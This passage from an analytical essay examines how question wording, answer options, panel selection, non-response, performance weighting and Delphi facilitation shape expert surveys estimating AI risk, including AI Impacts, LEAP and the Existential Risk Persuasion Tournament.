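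Some differences in wording should also have made the five-option answers higher. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would arrive. Other differences work in the opposite direction. Someone might think people will probably lose control of their future to machines but still live comfortably, and so count this as disempowerment without calling it "extremely bad". A question that names only extinction may also lead respondents to think harder about how it could happen.

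The number of options can't easily explain the whole difference. The mean answer was 9% with five options and 16.2% for the broad direct question. Under the formula, the gap is *w* times the difference between 50% and 20%, so a gap of 7.2 points requires a *w* of 0.24. But half of the respondents to the direct question gave 5% or less. Even a person who saw no risk would answer *w*/2, so *w* can't be above 0.1 for these respondents. Either *w* is higher among the other respondents, or something other than the number of options accounts for part of the gap.

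Many respondents also showed no pull toward equal shares. Grace and colleagues report that 64% gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome, so the other 36% gave at least one of them zero, which nobody with a positive *w* would do. They also cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues with the same kinds of outcome, in which 524 researchers gave a median of only 2% to "extremely bad", compared with the 20% that equal shares would have given.

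Even a weak pull could matter, though, for a figure as low as 5%, the median for the worst of the five outcomes in 2023. Someone who answers 5% believes the probability is 3.3% if *w* is 0.1, and 1.25% if *w* is 0.2. An organizer could measure the effect by describing the worst outcome to everyone in the same words and randomly giving half the respondents one alternative to it and the other half four. The existing questions can't isolate this effect because they change both the description and the number of options.

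Opinion changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys even though both offered the same options, so the choice of options cannot explain the change. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance, and the mean probability was 14%. A year later the figures were 38% and 9%. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents from the two original ones had very similar opinions to the whole sample. The ten-point fall in the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance is about as large as the biggest difference between the five-option question and a direct one, which was 13 points.

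### Three scenarios for 2030

The first survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, offered the options that have drawn the most criticism. Panelists read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, which covered what AI would be able to do, whether or not people used it. A capability counted only if the system worked about as reliably as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary for the same time.

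Even "slow progress" included many advances. AI could do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. It could review the literature on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student and make a three-minute song that listeners judged equal to a major label's. In some modern homes, robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. But AI rarely found new solutions to difficult problems, and nearly all scientific breakthroughs still came from laboratories run by people.

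The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offered no scenario in which progress stalled, and panelists couldn't answer "none of these". In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, Yarrow argued that this could anchor the answers, because a panelist who sees so much progress described as "slow" may take it as the least she should expect. Yarrow would have used stagnation or modest, incremental progress as the lowest scenario. Another reader suggested defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI could already do.

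One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The instructions acknowledged that people might disagree with the descriptions or expect fast progress in some abilities and slow progress in others. The author thought the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this, and said the question was never meant to measure extreme possibilities. More scenarios would lengthen an already long question, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range.

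This answers the objection that the scenarios didn't cover some beliefs, since a panelist who expected no progress could count it as "slow". But it doesn't answer the objection about anchoring, because options can influence people's judgments even when they understand the instructions. The decision analysts in Fox and Clemen's research were also sophisticated, and the options still influenced them. Nobody knows how large the influence was on LEAP's panelists, because LEAP did not publish a comparison with a different set of scenarios.

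The formula suggests that the number of scenarios alone would have had a modest effect. If the organizers had added a stagnation scenario and *w* were again 0.2, the equal-share part of the answer for the slow end of the list would have risen by 3.3 points, from 6.7 (one option in three) to 10 (two in four). The organizers lost more by not seeing how many people expected much less progress than the slow scenario described. The average expert gave "slow" 28%, a figure that combines stagnation with systems that can do a day's programming.

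People also disagree about what AI can already do, a problem that adding options at the bottom would not have fixed. The LEAP author reported that some panelists thought AI had reached the slow scenario by the time they answered. Two people might expect the same systems in 2030 but choose different scenarios because they have different standards for reliable work. The team had tried a version with a section on current capabilities but worried about the extra burden.

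### A share of votes reported as a probability

The criticism of the scenarios is separate from the reporting error described earlier, in which the institute took a prediction that "rapid" would get 23% of panelists' votes and presented it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The probability of an event can be far from the most likely share of experts who will say it happened. In Yarrow's example, a volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050, but the most likely share of volcanologists who will say it has erupted is close to 100%.

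Whether AI progress has been "rapid" is less clear-cut, so a forecaster also has to consider how likely the panel is to misjudge it. A critic who writes as titotal, whom Yarrow credits with persuading the institute to change its report, gave an example. A forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if it happens, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it doesn't.

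| What happens by 2030 | Her probability | Chance that the panel chooses "rapid" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is rapid | 23% | 90% | 20.7% |
| Progress is not rapid | 77% | 20% | 15.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 36.1% |

She gives rapid progress a 23% chance, but she gives the panel a 36% chance of choosing it. Possible errors raise the second figure because the panel could wrongly choose "rapid" in many more cases than it could wrongly reject it.

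LEAP asked for the share of panelists who would choose a scenario, not the chance that the panel as a whole would choose it. If we treat the 90% and 20% as shares of the panel, 36% is the average share she should expect. It is also her best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which uses squared error. If LEAP instead scored forecasts by their simple distance from the outcome, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. The best answer therefore depends on the scoring rule, which few respondents will have thought about while reading three long scenarios.

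If this forecaster had answered 23%, the published average, her belief *b* would have to satisfy 0.9*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) = 0.23, which makes it about 4%. Someone who trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct could give the same answer and mean a 23% chance of rapid progress. We can't tell from the published average which kind of panelist was typical. Some panelists probably ignored the voting element and gave their own probability, and one superforecaster later said that he had.

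The organizers had good reason to ask about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count its panelists' answers and reward accurate forecasts. Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. That person's forecast of everyone else's answers is still useful, and the institute can score it. But such a forecast mixes the panelist's view of AI with his view of his colleagues. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may see an even chance of rapid progress, or may think the panel will answer roughly at random. titotal therefore suggested asking for the panelists' own probabilities as well as a prediction the institute could score.

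By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement. Karger pointed out that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that this one question made little difference to them. titotal agreed that the error did not invalidate the rest of the report, which covered 18 questions. But this question came closest to asking whether AI would soon transform the world, and the announcement had cited it twice. Rewording the report can't establish how panelists understood the question when they answered it.

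### Was "slow" really slow?

Yarrow called the slow scenario "extremely aggressive" and described it as nearly or fully artificial general intelligence. In a later comment, Yarrow put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. As evidence, Yarrow noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032.

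This forecast already looks far too confident. METR has found that the software tasks AI models can complete about half the time are quickly getting longer. New models also soon beat experts' forecasts for the difficult programming problems mentioned earlier. Freelance jobs may be messier than these tests, but the slow scenario required success on only about half of the eight-hour jobs.

Progress in programming is weak evidence about household robots, so it doesn't show that AI has achieved everything in the slow scenario. But in late 2026 four years remained until the deadline, and the scenario allowed for robots that were slow and needed occasional help. Panelists were also choosing the best overall match, so not every detail had to come true.

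The complaint about the design still holds, even though the forecast was weak. In 2025 some informed people expected progress to stall, and a question meant to show the range of opinion should have let them say so. If AI keeps improving quickly, though, leaving out faster scenarios may be a bigger problem than leaving out slower ones. The rapid scenario, the fastest on the list, included AI systems that compress years of research into days or weeks. Organizers can't know whether progress will be slower or faster than every scenario they list, so the reason for adding a slower one is also a reason for adding a faster one.

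## Which experts take part

Even when the question and answer options are fixed, an organizer can change the result by changing who answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists in existential risk estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the specialists' was 4.75%, more than twelve times as high, and a newspaper could have reported either figure as expert opinion.

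### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Someone estimating the risk from AI would ideally know how fast AI systems will improve, whether their makers can control them, how governments will react, and how often forecasts of unprecedented disasters come true. Nobody is an expert in all four subjects, so organizers choose among people who know only some of them.

Organizers usually choose researchers who have published on machine learning, because they know the technology and have watched it develop. Organizers can also find them by a simple rule, such as authorship at certain conferences, without judging anyone's merits. But Grace and colleagues, who used this rule, note that these researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect how AI develops.

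Specialists in AI safety or governance have studied the danger itself. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of AI systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's comparison to software developers, who aren't necessarily cybersecurity experts. But many people go into safety research because they already think the danger is serious, so a panel of them would probably give high estimates even if the danger were small.

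Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, and few of them have a professional stake in the answer. But their record comes mostly from questions about politics and economics that resolve within a few years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Nobody yet knows whether skill at short-range forecasting extends to forecasts for 2100.

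Organizers sometimes turn to practitioners, who would have to deal with the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security officials because they act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. An official may also know better than any researcher how quickly a government department responds to a warning. An official's estimate of when machines will surpass scientists is weaker evidence, since it probably comes from the same reports everyone else reads.

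An organizer who asks one of these groups for the total risk therefore relies on its members for some judgments outside their expertise. Dividing the question among groups would avoid this, but someone would then have to decide how to divide it and how to combine the answers.

### Invited, willing and counted

The organizer's definition of expertise determines only who is invited. Some invitees will decline, and the organizer may later exclude some participants or give their answers less weight. Each step can change the mix of opinions in the final figure.

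Suppose that machine-learning researchers put a risk at 1% on average and safety specialists put it at 10%. With 80% researchers and 20% specialists, the panel's mean is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

If the proportions are reversed, the mean rises to 8.2%. The published risk estimate nearly triples even though no expert has changed their mind. Each shift of ten percentage points in the panel's make-up moves the mean by 0.9 points.

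The median, by contrast, would be 1% for the first panel and 10% for the second if everyone in each group gave exactly the group's average. The smaller group would have no effect on the median until it became the majority, when the median would jump. Real groups have a spread of opinions, which smooths the jump, but a median can still be very sensitive to the mix when the two groups are about the same size.

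To include all three steps, let *n* be the number of people invited from a group, *r* the share who accept, *w* the weight each answer receives and *m* the group's average answer. The pooled mean is

Σ *n r w m* / Σ *n r w*, summed over the groups.

Inviting equal numbers from each group can still produce an unbalanced panel if one group accepts more often. Suppose an organizer invites 1,000 people from each group, and 5% of the researchers and 20% of the specialists accept. The panel then has 50 researchers and 200 specialists, and its mean is again 8.2%. The organizer could restore the balance by giving each researcher's answer four times the weight of a specialist's, which brings the mean to 5.5%.

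How a facilitator should weight groups of experts depends on what the figure is for. A survey meant to describe opinion in a profession should weight groups by their actual size, which would give safety specialists little weight because they are a small part of AI research. An estimate meant to be as accurate as possible should give more weight to the experts who know more, even if they are few. Neither purpose justifies letting the mix depend on who answered the invitation email. Press reports seldom distinguish between the two purposes.

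### The same question put to several groups

The persuasion tournament is valuable because its groups answered the same questions during the same months. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted people with different claims to knowledge about humanity's future. It invited superforecasters, who had earned the title in earlier forecasting competitions. To find experts, it wrote to organizations working on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and advertised on blogs and social media. It then screened hundreds of applicants and chose 80, including 32 specialists in AI and 15 in existential risk generally.

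Grace and colleagues report the groups' median probabilities of extinction caused by AI by 2100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The superforecasters clearly differ from the general existential-risk experts. The order of the three expert groups is much less certain because their intervals overlap widely. There were only 15 general experts, so replacing a few of them could have changed that group's median considerably.

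Experts on nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2% for the risk from AI, which is outside their field. Their answer was closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters', so technical knowledge of AI probably can't explain most of the gap between those two groups. People who study catastrophes professionally, or who volunteer to discuss them for months, may tend to take all catastrophes more seriously. An organizer could help separate the effects of studying and volunteering by adding a panel of academics from unrelated fields who would commit the same amount of time. If they also answered around 2%, the sort of person who volunteers would seem to matter more than knowledge of catastrophes.

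The gap between the groups remained even though participants had months to debate, exchanged millions of words, and had a reward for persuading others. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's later adversarial collaboration also stayed far apart. Any pooled estimate from these groups therefore depends heavily on how many people the organizer recruited from each.

The groups' records don't settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. They disagreed about where those developments would lead, which no result from 2025 could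 show.

### Do experts disagree because of what they know?

Field ran a survey to try to explain such disagreements, emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as the neutral point.

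| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

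Field describes two worldviews behind these answers: AI as a tool that people can control, and AI as an agent that may escape control. On the first statement, a panel of only academics would lean slightly towards calling the risks overstated. Replacing 16% of them with safety researchers would lower the average to neutral, and replacing more would make it lean the other way. An organizer could therefore choose between two opposite headlines by adding or removing a few people. On the last statement, every group's average was well above neutral, so no mixture of the three would have reversed the result.

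The safety researchers' column should carry little weight because it represents about ten people, most of whom came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. Safety researchers elsewhere may be less united.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it. Field asked participants to read a short passage, which for most was a warning about advanced technology, and their views changed very little. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics just haven't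 heard the arguments.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors. Eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations.

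Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion may not hold among AI researchers in general, because an organizer who looks for people who write about a subject will mostly find people who think it matters. One interviewee, a PhD student, doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Field and colleagues say their sample was not random and make no claim about a consensus.

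In the interviews, researchers at the leading AI companies tended to see a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Some participants added that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and skeptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. An organizer who recruits from the companies therefore gets people who have better access to the evidence but may have been believers before they saw it. She can't tell from her results how much the evidence and any earlier belief each shaped their answers.

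### Officials and foreign-policy specialists

Two surveys in 2026 were not limited to AI researchers. For one of them, the Institute for Security and Technology sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 111 people who completed the survey, 87% had worked for the US government. Most (85%) already dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, so the group was not typical of national security staff.

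The foreword to the institute's report says the sample size was meant to ensure that respondents were "not overly biased in either direction". But a sample of any size recruited through the same contacts would have had the same slant. The methods section does acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important policy issue.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for human extinction, and people could lose control of an AI system without dying out. The superforecasters also answered four years earlier, before much of the recent progress in AI. The gap between the two numbers combines the effects of the question, the date and the panel, which nobody can separate afterwards, so it is not good evidence that officials are far more alarmed. The same problem affects comparisons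 with the one in four respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts how AI and its governance will shape the world of 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expect governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expect domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. These findings include no probability of extinction to compare with the tournament's. The security practitioners also had little confidence that governments were prepared, but the two surveys used different wording, so only the general direction of their answers can be compared, not the percentages.

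### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts survey offers the best evidence on which invited experts reply. In 2023, 15% of the invited authors replied. If their opinions differ from those of the other 85%, the results have non-response bias.

The team tried to prevent this as well as measure it. It offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone, which should have attracted people with no special interest in the subject. The vague invitation should also have helped, although it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organizers.

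About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, and respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% left early and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invitees in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

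These differences affect the overall result only if the groups also differ in opinion. Respondents from industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, 5%. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, compared with 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America, so the shortage of Asian respondents probably made the overall result less alarming.

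Opinions also varied little between the original two venues and the four added in 2023. Forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task differed by about three months. Forecasts of when every occupation would be automated differed by about six years, which is small for an event forecast to be 93 years away.

Scientific American reported two criticisms that these checks need to address, both from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. She objected that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that the sample would miss busy people like her and lean towards junior researchers. She had ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers email asking her to do more work.

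Mitchell was right about who replies, as the figure for highly cited authors shows. But citation counts made little difference to the answers. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 59% of those with 1,000 citations and 56% of those with 10,000. Time in the field made more difference, with the share falling to 48% among people who had spent at least 20 years in it. Her point about ethics conferences still stands, because agreement among people who publish at six technical venues can't show what those who publish elsewhere would have said.

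Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Refusals based on opinion are harder to deal with, because comparing respondents and non-respondents by gender, employer or citations can't show whether their opinions differ. A skeptic and a believer may look identical on all three.

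Besides the 2,778 people who responded to the AI Impacts survey, 492 opened it and answered nothing. If all 492 left because they thought the risk was below 5%, adding them to the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes would lower the share who put the risk at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. The median would drop just below 5%. That assumption is extreme, because AI Impacts says these people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

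Most non-respondents never opened the survey. Suppose half of all the invited researchers would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. For that group to make up 58% of respondents, as it did in the results, its members must have responded 1.38 times as often as the other half, at rates of about 17.4% and 12.6%. That gap is no bigger than those the team found for women and highly cited authors. If only 20% of the invited researchers held that view, they would have had to respond about 5.5 times as often as the rest, at rates of roughly 44% and 8%. A vague invitation seems unlikely to have produced so large a gap.

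So the checks can't rule out a true median somewhat below 5%, but they make it very unlikely that only a small minority of these authors worry about extinction. AI Impacts' best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm, but there could still be some selection, because someone who has thought little about a subject may find it silly and delete the invitation.

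Other statistics from the survey may be less robust than the median. People who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. If they were more likely to respond, their answers will have raised the mean and the share of answers above 10%. An appendix table in the paper suggests an even stronger link between thinking about the issue and pessimism, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That table is hard to reconcile with the main result, in which 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%. If both were correct, almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount about the issue could have answered above 10%.

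### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

An organizer can also use a test to decide whose answers count. In Cooke's Classical Model, introduced earlier, experts answer seed questions along with the questions of interest. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if she is well calibrated.

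The analyst counts the share *s*ᵢ of true answers that fell in each range and compares it with the expected share *p*ᵢ:

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

*I* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. To get the expert's calibration score, the analyst compares 2*NI*, where *N* is the number of seed questions, with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

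Here are the calibration scores of three experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| True answers in each of the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 |

The second expert receives about 22 times the third expert's weight if their information scores are equal, even though they could differ on just two questions. An organizer who replaced two of the ten seed questions could unknowingly change an expert's influence by that much.

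For AI risk, the organizer must also decide which field the seeds come from. Suppose a machine-learning researcher puts a risk at 10% and a biosecurity specialist puts it at 1%. On seeds about AI benchmarks, the researcher might score 0.55 and the specialist 0.014. With equal information scores and no cut-off, the researcher would have about 98% of the weight, and the pooled risk would be 9.8%. If the seeds were about disease outbreaks instead and the scores were reversed, the pooled risk would be 1.2%. Choosing the seeds therefore has the same effect as choosing a panel more lopsided than 80/20, even though the procedure looks like an impartial exam.

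Evidence from other fields suggests that the weights are useful but depend partly on which seeds are used. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke examined 33 professional studies that had used the model. When they used the same seeds to set the weights and test the result, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of the studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the seeds and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26, still far more than chance would produce. The advantage on the held-out seeds came from narrower ranges, since the performance-weighted estimates were less well calibrated there than the equally weighted ones.

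Those studies mostly concerned quantities similar to those in their seed questions. No seed question closely resembles human extinction, so an organizer has to use questions about events that will resolve soon. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on such questions overall. Weighting by scores like these would count the two groups about equally and leave their disagreement unchanged. An organizer who used only the questions about AI might give more weight to whoever had expected faster progress. But two people who both expect powerful AI soon would do equally well on those questions, even if one thinks it will be safe and the other thinks it will kill everyone.

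## What facilitators do with the answers

Members of a Delphi panel learn what the others think only through the facilitator's summary, so the facilitator can influence the second round even when the questions and the members stay the same. The organizer of a one-off survey doesn't send respondents a summary, but must still combine their answers into a single figure.

### Panels that received false results

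Researchers can measure the influence of feedback by falsifying it. If experts revise only because a second look improves their judgment, a false report of the group's opinion should make no difference. In an early attempt, reported in 1971, the education researchers Cyphert and Gant sent back a false, high score for a statement their panel had rated below average. The panel then rated it above average.

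Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer followed such a shift over several rounds, in an experiment they describe in Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method: Techniques and Applications* (1975). Twenty-one members of a transportation planning class rated the importance of nine goals for a proposed transport link on a nine-point scale. Between rounds they saw a chart of the class's ratings for each goal, with the mean. After the first round, the experimenters falsified the chart for one goal, which was to keep construction and operating costs low, to make the class appear to care about it much less than it did. They picked this goal partly because the class already agreed fairly well on its importance, and they expected the false chart to surprise most people.

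In the second round, ratings moved towards the false mean. Comparing the charts for the two rounds shows that at least 8 of the 21 people (38%) must have changed their rating of the falsified goal. For the goals with honest feedback, this minimum never exceeded 29%.

The class then saw its real second-round ratings, and by the third round opinion looked much as it had at the start. Scheibe and colleagues report that the ratings stayed slightly lower through the fourth round, five days later. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the goal's mean fell by 0.28, from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, while the means of four honestly reported goals changed by more, one of them by 0.90. Still, none of the other eight means fell.

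The class had no comparison group and received false feedback only once. A 1977 experiment with US Air Force officers avoided both limitations. Two groups of thirty officers judged the same thirty factual statements. One group received false statistics on fifteen of the statements and the other group on the remaining fifteen, so each served as a comparison for the other. The false statistics were highly effective at moving answers to the value the experimenter wanted, and extra rounds strengthened the effect. In a similar experiment, people who knew more than enough mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes also mostly moved towards a false group answer.

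These participants were students and officers, and nothing depended on their answers. An AI researcher with a settled view might ignore a surprising group average. But few of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about the questions, and people who haven't have more reason to treat the average as information.

### Honest summaries also differ

Even facilitators who report results accurately have to choose which results to report. In the earlier example, five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The expert who said 10% learns that she is below the group if the facilitator reports the mean, 15.6%, but above it if the facilitator reports the median, 5%.

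Suppose everyone then moves a quarter of the way towards the reported figure. The panel's new median is 7.65% if they saw the mean, but stays at 5% if they saw the median. Both reports were accurate, but reporting the mean makes the final result about one and a half times as large.

Facilitators often report the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. In another chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, Mulgrave and Ducanis describe how a class of 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, responded to this kind of feedback. The researchers compared the students who scored as most and least dogmatic on a personality test. In the second round, students whose answer lay outside the range changed it between 51% and 76% of the time, depending on the type of question and their level of dogmatism, while those inside the range changed theirs between 5% and 30% of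 the time.

Some of that difference would exist even without pressure, because people with unusual answers are more likely to have made a mistake. But the facilitator also decides who counts as unusual by choosing the range. Up to half the panel can fall outside the interquartile range, compared with at most a fifth for a range covering the middle 80%. Mulgrave and Ducanis expected dogmatic people to be more stubborn but found that they changed their answers more often. The researchers suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority, and that the group's median was the only one available.

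### Facts and reasons

Giving people information about the subject seems to improve their accuracy more than giving them extra detail about the group. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers after feedback. Showing people their own percentile in the group improved accuracy no more than showing them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles raised accuracy by a statistically significant amount and led people to change more of their answers.

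A fact about a general-knowledge question is easier to evaluate than an argument about extinction, so the result may not carry over fully. In the persuasion tournament, the groups were still far apart after months of argument. But reasons also make bad feedback easier to spot. The false chart in the transportation experiment came with no written comments. If a facilitator reports that the panel considers a risk negligible but can't pass on any argument for that view, an expert has grounds for suspicion.

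When feedback to a panel includes reasons, someone has to edit them. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, study how large a panel can become before its members have too much to read. A facilitator who receives fifty comments might pass on ten, and she decides which ten, in what order, and whether to introduce a view as "several experts argued" or "one expert felt". Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, count among the weaknesses of the conventional method that facilitators' framing and judgment influence how the panel sees its own opinions.

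Participants can also revise their answers insincerely. After the transportation exercise, those who had conformed most to the most common rating were the least satisfied with the process and reported the most difficulty exchanging ideas through the feedback. Scheibe and colleagues worry that anonymity, which is meant to protect dissenters, may have encouraged participants to give in "only on paper". When answers converge, an analyst can't tell whether people have changed their minds or lost interest in arguing.

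### How a panel comes to "agree"

Many Delphi studies report a consensus if the share of experts who agree passes a threshold. Speed and Metwally describe the usual thresholds, 70% to 80%, as arbitrary. If 73 of 100 experts rate a risk as serious, a facilitator would report a consensus with a 70% threshold but not with a 75% one. The result also depends on which answers count as agreement. Facilitators often merge the top two answers on a five-point scale, so they can report full consensus even when a panel is evenly divided between "somewhat serious" and "extremely serious".

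Another common test of agreement is whether the middle half of the answers falls within a narrow range. Suppose 16 of 20 experts rate a danger at 8 out of 10 and the other four rate it at 1. The middle half all said 8, so the interquartile range is zero and the panel counts as being in perfect agreement, even though a fifth of the experts hold the opposite view.

Percentage thresholds are very coarse in small panels. Speed and Metwally call consensus strong when at least 75% of experts agree and share reasons, and they give a weaker grade for 67–74% agreement. In a panel of six, four experts make 66.7% and five make 83.3%, so an item can get the weaker grade only if the facilitator rounds up. Without rounding, a single expert can move an item from no consensus to strong consensus.

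Scheibe and colleagues propose stopping when opinion is stable, whether or not the experts agree. They use the comparison of charts described above to find the smallest share of the panel that could have changed their ratings between rounds, and call a distribution stable when that share is less than 15%. They chose 15% because about that share of people changed their rating even when it was already the most common one. By this test, eight of their nine goals were stable by the third round.

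This test has the advantage of preserving a real split. A panel divided between 1% and 50% can be stable, in which case the facilitator would report two camps. But the test can miss movement. If three people go from 4 to 6 and three others go from 6 to 4, the chart doesn't change. The 15% is also a rough figure from one small class, as the test's inventors acknowledge.

Drop-out can produce a consensus without anyone changing their mind. For example, 60 of 100 experts might agree with a statement in the first round and 40 disagree. Before the last round, 10% of those who agreed might leave, along with half of those who disagreed, perhaps because the dissenters are tired of explaining an unpopular view.

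| | Agree | Disagree | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Last round | 54 | 20 | 73% |

The panel has now passed a 70% threshold. The facilitator could discover why by checking the first-round answers of the 74 people who stayed, 73% of whom already agreed then. Real panels can lose far more people. Speed and Metwally cite a review in which some studies lost more than 90% of their participants. *The Delphi Technique* (2007), a guide by Hsu and Sandford, advises organizers to consider the danger of low response rates together with the danger of unintentionally guiding the panel's feedback.

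### When language models run the panel

It is hard to know how much any of this affected a particular study, because nobody can take the same experts back to the first round and give them a different summary. An organizer can do this with language models in place of the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) use models as both the panel and the mediator. They usually give one model five different experts to play, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and these simulated experts go through the usual Delphi rounds.

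Because all the inputs are written down, the organizer can change one and rerun the study with the others unchanged. Using GPT-5.1 to repeat a human study of AI-assisted ransomware cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. A three-round Delphi study with human experts typically takes three or four months.

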